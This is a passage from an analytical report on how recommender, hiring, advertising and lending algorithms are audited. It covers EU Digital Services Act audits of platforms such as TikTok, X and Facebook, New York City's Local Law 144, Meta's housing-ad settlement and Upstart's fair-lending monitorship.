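Article 27 requires platforms to explain in plain language the main parameters of their recommender systems, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. It also requires platforms that offer several ranking options to let users choose between them. Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling the user.

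Article 27 comes closer than any other rule in these programmes to requiring platforms to explain how their systems weight signals. But a platform can comply by describing the weighting in words, without publishing any weights.

### How the first auditors checked relative importance

The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy research centre, compared how the first auditors checked these duties. The table draws on its summary, *From Ambiguity to Accountability*, and covers only the part of Article 27 about relative importance.

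| Platform | What the auditor did |
|---|---|
| Facebook | Questioned managers, inspected a half-yearly review of the documents that describe each ranking system, and looked at one sample change |
| YouTube | Went through the process with managers, read the public explanation and judged whether it was reasonable |
| Pinterest | Matched parameters, such as search history and demographic information, with the terms and conditions |
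| Snapchat | Confirmed that the terms and policies described the most significant criteria |
| TikTok | Inspected internal documents on the most significant criteria and the reasons for their importance |
| X | Read public and internal documents, and noted that the reasons for relative importance might not stay the same |

Most of these steps compare one description with another. None of them measures a signal's effective weight, as a removal test would.

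The platforms also supplied many of the definitions. TikTok told its auditor that "main parameters" meant broad categories of signals: information about the user, the content and the user's interactions. Suppose a feed that used this definition cut its reply weight as sharply as X had by August 2026, enough to swap posts A and B in the earlier example. The public explanation would still be accurate because replies would still count as interactions, so an auditor who checked it against the code would pass both versions.

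X's auditor came closest to addressing this problem. It wrote that, because of the kind of models X used, the reasons for the parameters' relative importance might not be static or continuous. If that's right, one yearly explanation can't describe the whole year. The auditor also reported cutting back its planned testing under Article 27 because the experts it needed were unavailable.

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) uses the first-round reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok to compare how the auditors tested the same duties. EY audited the first three and KPMG audited TikTok.

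| Platform | Does the user's choice of ranking option work? | Can advertisers target people by sensitive data, such as health? |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Compared recommendations before and after changing the options, and concluded that the choice had an effect | Checked that advertisers couldn't select sensitive categories |
| Facebook and Instagram | Checked that the option existed and was easy to reach | Relied on contracts that assign responsibility for the data in a campaign |
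| TikTok | Couldn't confirm that the options worked throughout the year | Tested whether the system blocked advertisements with forbidden keywords |

EY tested what effect the choice had on YouTube, but on Facebook and Instagram it tested only whether users could make the choice. It did not report how large the effect on YouTube was. None of the advertising tests would detect the use of proxies. For example, an advertiser who can't target people by illness might still reach people who have it by selecting interests associated with it.

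The TikTok result is the most relevant to repeated audits. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, KPMG found that the options altered the recommendations. But KPMG couldn't say that they had done so for the whole period, because it couldn't get enough evidence about all the changes TikTok had made to its recommender systems. The rule that audits should leave no gap assumes that the auditor can look back over the year. Without a complete change log and stored versions of the system, a yearly audit of a feed in effect checks only the version running when the auditor arrives.

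Solarova and colleagues also noticed that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditor admitted such limits, while other platforms received positive ones even though their auditors faced similar difficulties. A platform can therefore look worse than its competitors because its auditor was more candid. The researchers had only the public versions of the reports, so the confidential parts may describe more testing.

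Outside tests suggest why documents alone are weak evidence. Solarova and colleagues cite research on the reasons TikTok gives users for recommending a video. The test accounts had never commented on anything, yet for 34% of their videos TikTok said they had commented on similar ones. An auditor who relied on these explanations to learn which signals mattered would have counted comments that did not exist.

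### Duties that the first auditors left out

*Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) reports that EY gave no opinion on 14 of Facebook's duties under the Digital Services Act, and KPMG gave none on six of TikTok's, because the European Commission was already investigating compliance with those duties. The auditors reasoned that the Commission might hold evidence they hadn't seen. Holznagel argues that the Act contains no such exception, and that an audit would be most useful for these duties.

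The gaps included the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as harm to users' mental health. Under these duties, an auditor could ask whether a ranking system's priorities are harmful, not just whether the platform has described them. EY also stated in its YouTube report that it gave no assurance about how the algorithms were designed, operated or monitored. KPMG and Deloitte made similar statements in their reports on TikTok and LinkedIn.

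EY also left the meaning of the law to its client. Its agreement with Meta excluded opinions on legal interpretation, so the criteria for Facebook were mostly the words of the law and Meta's own definitions. Holznagel gives an example of what this can miss. Campaign groups had complained that Facebook's feed without profiling did not stay switched on, but EY never considered whether Article 38 required a lasting choice, so it did not mention the problem.

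X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, examined the risk duties during an investigation and reported seeing no evidence that X's risk assessments were robust and effective. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement* (2025) notes that X was the only company to get a negative opinion on these duties in the first round, while four others got no opinion because of investigations. X may have been the worst platform, but it also had the auditor most willing to give an opinion.

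The first audits did make some facts public. Facebook's report, for example, revealed that the company considered a response to a complaint timely if it came within 72 hours, and that it began suspending repeat offenders at seven violations in a year. Outsiders needed these numbers to check the company's performance.

### The second and third rounds

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the audit opinions from the first two rounds. KPMG is one of the auditors, so it is partly reviewing its own work.

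| Duty | Negative opinions, 2024 | Negative opinions, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All duties together | 11% | 6% |
| Recommender systems (Articles 27 and 38) | 13% to 25%, depending on the part | 0% |
| Telling people what the platform decided about content they reported | 15% | 43% |
| Giving priority to reports from approved organisations | 0% | 23% |
| Giving users reasons for removing or restricting their content | 26% | 5% |

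The negative opinions on recommender systems disappeared within a year. KPMG says that weak internal controls had caused those on Article 27, and that platforms now disclose their main parameters successfully. After two rounds, however, many platforms still gave too little detail about how they weight and prioritise those parameters, which is what an auditor of weights most needs to know. Their auditors treated this as a comment rather than a failure.

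KPMG also found that no platform's internal controls were good enough for auditors to rely on them alone when examining recommender systems, so every auditor had to do at least some direct testing of the systems.

It's hard to tell how much of the overall improvement is real. Four of the 23 services in the second round were new, so the percentages for the two rounds cover different sets of platforms. Not every report named the test the auditor had used for each duty. Auditors also have a lot of freedom to decide whether a weakness deserves a comment or a negative.

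FTI Consulting found many problems in X's first audit. In the second, X received no negative opinion on any individual duty, although the overall opinion was negative because of the Commission's investigations. X may have changed auditors, since the file name of its reply to the second audit includes BDO, another accounting firm. If it did, nobody can tell from the opinions alone whether X had improved or the new auditor was more lenient. To find out, an auditor could repeat some of FTI's tests exactly, as with the old test-account scripts described earlier.

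That reply also shows that an audit can lead to no action. X (2025) records that the auditor gave a positive opinion with comments on the duty to inform users about bodies that settle disputes, but recommended no measures because X had defined a process for the duty.

The second round of audits did find other problems. Wikipedia was the only service without a negative opinion in the first round and had the largest share of them in the second. Negative opinions about notifying people of decisions nearly tripled. In each case the second audit may have found an old fault that the first one missed, or the service may have got worse. The published opinions don't show which. A missed fault would mean the first audit was too shallow, while a new one would mean the yearly schedule worked as intended.

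Meßmer and Degeling (2023) foresaw part of this problem in *Auditing Recommender Systems*, warning that without clear guidelines platforms could use audits to make their practices look legitimate, or "audit-washing". They proposed that auditors start from a specific scenario, such as a young adult in a personal crisis whose feed fills up with posts about self-harm. The auditor would choose a way to measure how often this happens, take the measurement and publish enough detail for others to repeat it. If the scenario and measurement stayed the same each year, a change in the result would be much more informative than a change from "negative" to "positive with comments".

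The platforms were still publishing their third-round reports in December 2026. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, examined four topics in the filings of 12 services: guidelines on protecting minors, checks on users' ages, generative AI, and scams. The weighting of ranking signals was not one of them. They also report that FTI Consulting, which audits the pornography site Pornhub, found it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. Pornhub again refused to check the age of every visitor, arguing that this would push people to less safe sites, and the auditor has no power to make it change.

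The schedule is also slow. Google's second audit covered June 2024 to May 2025, and that round's reports came out around the end of November 2025. By the earlier mean-delay formula, the public would wait a year on average to learn about a fault that began during the period, even if the auditor found it at the first attempt. For a fault that began in the first week, the wait would be nearly 18 months.

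### What the Commission found about TikTok's signals

The European Commission, not an auditor, made the clearest official finding about the weighting of a feed. In February 2026, it provisionally concluded that TikTok had not properly assessed how features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and its highly personalised recommender could harm users (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). In November, it told TikTok to change the feed itself (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026).

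advertising.gr's *Προειδοποίηση της Κομισιόν προς το TikTok για τις επιπτώσεις του αλγορίθμου του* reports that the European Commission found that TikTok's algorithm prioritizes watch time over users' requests to see less of something. When someone keeps watching videos about weight loss, the system treats this as interest and recommends more. Tapping "not interested" may not be enough to change the feed. The Commission suggested that TikTok rely more on what users explicitly ask for, stop using watch time as a signal for recommendations, and test its algorithm regularly.

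This claim is about effective weights, since it concerns what happens when two signals conflict. Outsiders could check it with matched accounts. The finding is preliminary, and TikTok can still examine the evidence and reply.

KPMG had left the same risk duties out of its first audit of TikTok because of the Commission's investigation. Its opinions on Articles 27 and 38 could not substitute for auditing those duties, because the articles require TikTok to explain its ranking and give users options. A platform could state openly that it puts watch time first and still comply with Article 27, however harmful that priority was.

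Something similar happened with Facebook's tools for reporting illegal content. EY left several of these duties out of its first audit. The Commission continued its own case, and in late 2026 it accepted binding commitments from Meta. According to Punto Informatico's *DSA*, people will need at most two clicks to report illegal content on Facebook and Instagram, instead of the current 11 to 20. Meta has four months to make the changes.

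Enforcement is slow too. KPMG counts 58 formal requests for information by the start of 2026, which led to 15 investigations. Only three had ended, two of them with binding commitments. The third ended in December 2025 with a €120 million fine against X, partly because its public archive of advertisements lacked essential data. X's second-round audit had contained no negative opinions on individual duties, although the auditor may have given no opinion on the archive duty.

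### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores or ranks job applicants and employees. Enforcement began in July 2023 (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). Employers must have an independent auditor examine the software every year, publish the results and tell candidates that they use it (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*).

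The main measure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest rate. If a tool recommends 40% of men and 30% of women for interviews, the impact ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. For tools that give scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool. It also doesn't require the auditor to identify the signals that produced the ratio. The tool might give heavy weight to unbroken employment, which would count against people who took time off to raise children, or it might favour hobbies that men mention more often. Either could produce a ratio of 0.75, but weighting unbroken employment raises the question of whether the job needs it, while favouring those hobbies is probably just a mistake. An employer can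 see from a yearly ratio that the gap has grown, but not which weight to change.

The larger problem has been that few employers publish anything. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The law applies only if an employer's software substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider who finds no report therefore can't tell whether the employer uses no such tool, believes its tool is exempt or has ignored the law.

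This also limits what anyone can learn from the published audits. If employers with bad ratios are more likely to decide that the law doesn't apply to them, the published ratios will look better than those of hiring tools in general, and another year of reports will have the same bias.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined how New York City enforced Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that he called enforcement "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate reviews of companies. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide on a compliance website, his staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city had found one.

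According to a newsletter from the Comptroller, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the city had the most trouble spotting violations when employers neither disclosed that they used AI nor posted an audit. The city has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

In this case, the useful follow-up was a review of the programme rather than of any tool. Two years of bias audits could not have shown how many employers were missing, because each audit covers only an employer that chose to take part.

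### Meta's housing advertisements

Meta's programme measured results more often and set a definite target. In June 2022, the US Justice Department sued Meta over the way it delivered housing advertisements, and the two sides settled. The department alleged that Meta's algorithms used characteristics such as race and sex to decide which users saw an advertisement, even when the advertiser had not asked for this. Meta agreed to build a new system to correct the delivery, now called the Variance Reduction System, which works roughly like this:

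1. The advertiser chooses who is eligible to see the advertisement.
2. Meta starts showing it and estimates the make-up of the audience so far by sex and by race or ethnicity. It estimates race from information such as surnames and places of residence, and adds random noise to protect privacy.
3. The system compares this audience with everyone who was eligible.
4. If they differ, it changes how strongly the advertisement competes for later viewers, to bring the two closer together.
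5. It repeats the comparison as more people see the advertisement.

The system modifies the result of the scoring rule, much as X's later adjustments do. Meta could reduce the gap without changing any weight in its prediction models.

If half the people eligible to see an advertisement are women, but women get 62% of its impressions (the times it appears), the variance is 12 percentage points. If the system lowers women's share to 58%, the variance falls to 8 points. The settlement required that, by the end of 2023, the variance be no more than 10% for 91.7% of the advertisements it covered when measured by sex, and for 81.0% when measured by race or ethnicity. Almost one in five of these advertisements could therefore exceed the limit for race or ethnicity under full compliance.

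Meta had to report on its compliance every four months, and Guidehouse, an independent reviewer, checked the results. Reports this frequent would reveal a failure of the system much sooner than a yearly audit. The settlement also set the measure and the target in advance, so Meta couldn't choose its own definition of success, which platforms could often do under the DSA.

The measure itself had weaknesses, however. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025), their study of the settlement, Imana, Shen and colleagues point out that the measure counts impressions, not people. If 250 women see an advertisement twice and 500 men see it once, each group gets 500 impressions and the variance is zero, although the advertisement has reached twice as many men. The measure also allows Meta to narrow a gap by showing the advertisement to fewer people from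 the favoured group, without reaching anyone new in the other.

The researchers then ran real advertisements, using only the tools available to any advertiser. They found that the system did reduce variance, as the programme claimed, but it also raised the cost of reaching each person, so fewer people saw an advertisement for the same money. They built an alternative that reached more people in every group at a lower cost, which showed that fairer delivery did not require the extra expense.

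The four-monthly reports were designed to show whether Meta had met its target, and more of them would not have shown whether the target was a good one. The settlement was due to end in June 2026, after which anyone checking whether the gap had returned would need either Meta's cooperation or outside tests like these.

### Upstart's lending model

Upstart is a US company whose model helps lenders decide whom to approve for a loan and at what interest rate. In 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center, a campaign group, ran a matched-pair test of a single signal by requesting quotes for invented applicants who differed only in where they had studied. A graduate of Howard University, a historically Black university, would have paid about $3,500 more for a loan than a graduate of New York University. This result gave the later monitor a specific concern to start from.

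Upstart then agreed with the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to let Relman Colfax examine its model. The firm published four reports between April 2021 and March 2024. It checked whether inputs stood in for race, measured differences between groups in approvals and prices, and searched for alternative models that treated the groups more equally while still predicting default well.

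Of the four programmes, the monitoring of Upstart examined most closely how the system weighted its signals. The monitor found that Black applicants were approved at significantly lower rates than white applicants. It also searched for alternative models, which involves changing how much influence the inputs have and measuring both the gap between groups and the accuracy of the predictions. It identified a less discriminatory alternative, but Upstart did not accept that it had to adopt such a model.

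The dispute was about accuracy. Suppose that, across 100 random test samples, the current model ranks a borrower who repays above one who defaults 78.0% of the time on average, varying by about half a percentage point between samples. An alternative scores 77.7% and closes a third of the approval gap. One could argue that the models are equally accurate for practical purposes, since the difference is smaller than the usual variation. One could also argue that a small average loss adds up over many thousands of loans, and that a lender shouldn't have to accept it. More samples would give a better estimate of the loss, but they wouldn't settle how much accuracy a lender should give up for a smaller gap.

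The monitorship ended with the fourth report, and this disagreement was still unresolved. The agreement was voluntary, and the monitor could recommend a model but not require it.

Repetition was clearly useful here because each report addressed questions the previous one had left open. The early reports set out the method and the facts about the model that the later search for an alternative relied on. By contrast, the DSA auditors often restarted the same checklist, and New York's auditors recalculated the same ratios. A single pre-deployment check with Upstart's full cooperation might have found the alternative sooner, but only if it had included a search for one, and many audits do not.

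### The EU AI Act's sequence of checks

The EU's AI Act relies mainly on a pre-deployment check, a check triggered by change, and monitoring, rather than on a yearly schedule. It covers high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, but not ordinary social media feeds. The provider must assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements before putting it on the market, repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, and monitor the system's performance throughout its life.

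For most hiring and credit systems, the provider does the assessment itself, so it may not be an audit in the sense used here. Some other systems, including certain biometric ones, may need to be assessed by an outside body, whose certificates expire after a few years.

The definition of a substantial modification is likely to be the hard part. If a system keeps learning after its release, changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial. This is sensible for small updates, which would otherwise each need a new assessment. But a provider could declare in advance that its tuner may move any weight by up to half at a time, and that limit would have allowed every step in the invented year of six approved changes.

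No record yet shows how providers will handle this, because the EU has postponed the duties. They will now apply from December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

Illinois will also require yearly audits of large companies that develop frontier AI models, the most capable kind, from 2028. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, which could let the evaluators see changes between formal audits. Both arrangements are meant to address the safety of frontier models, not to find out how a feed, a lender or an employer weights its signals.
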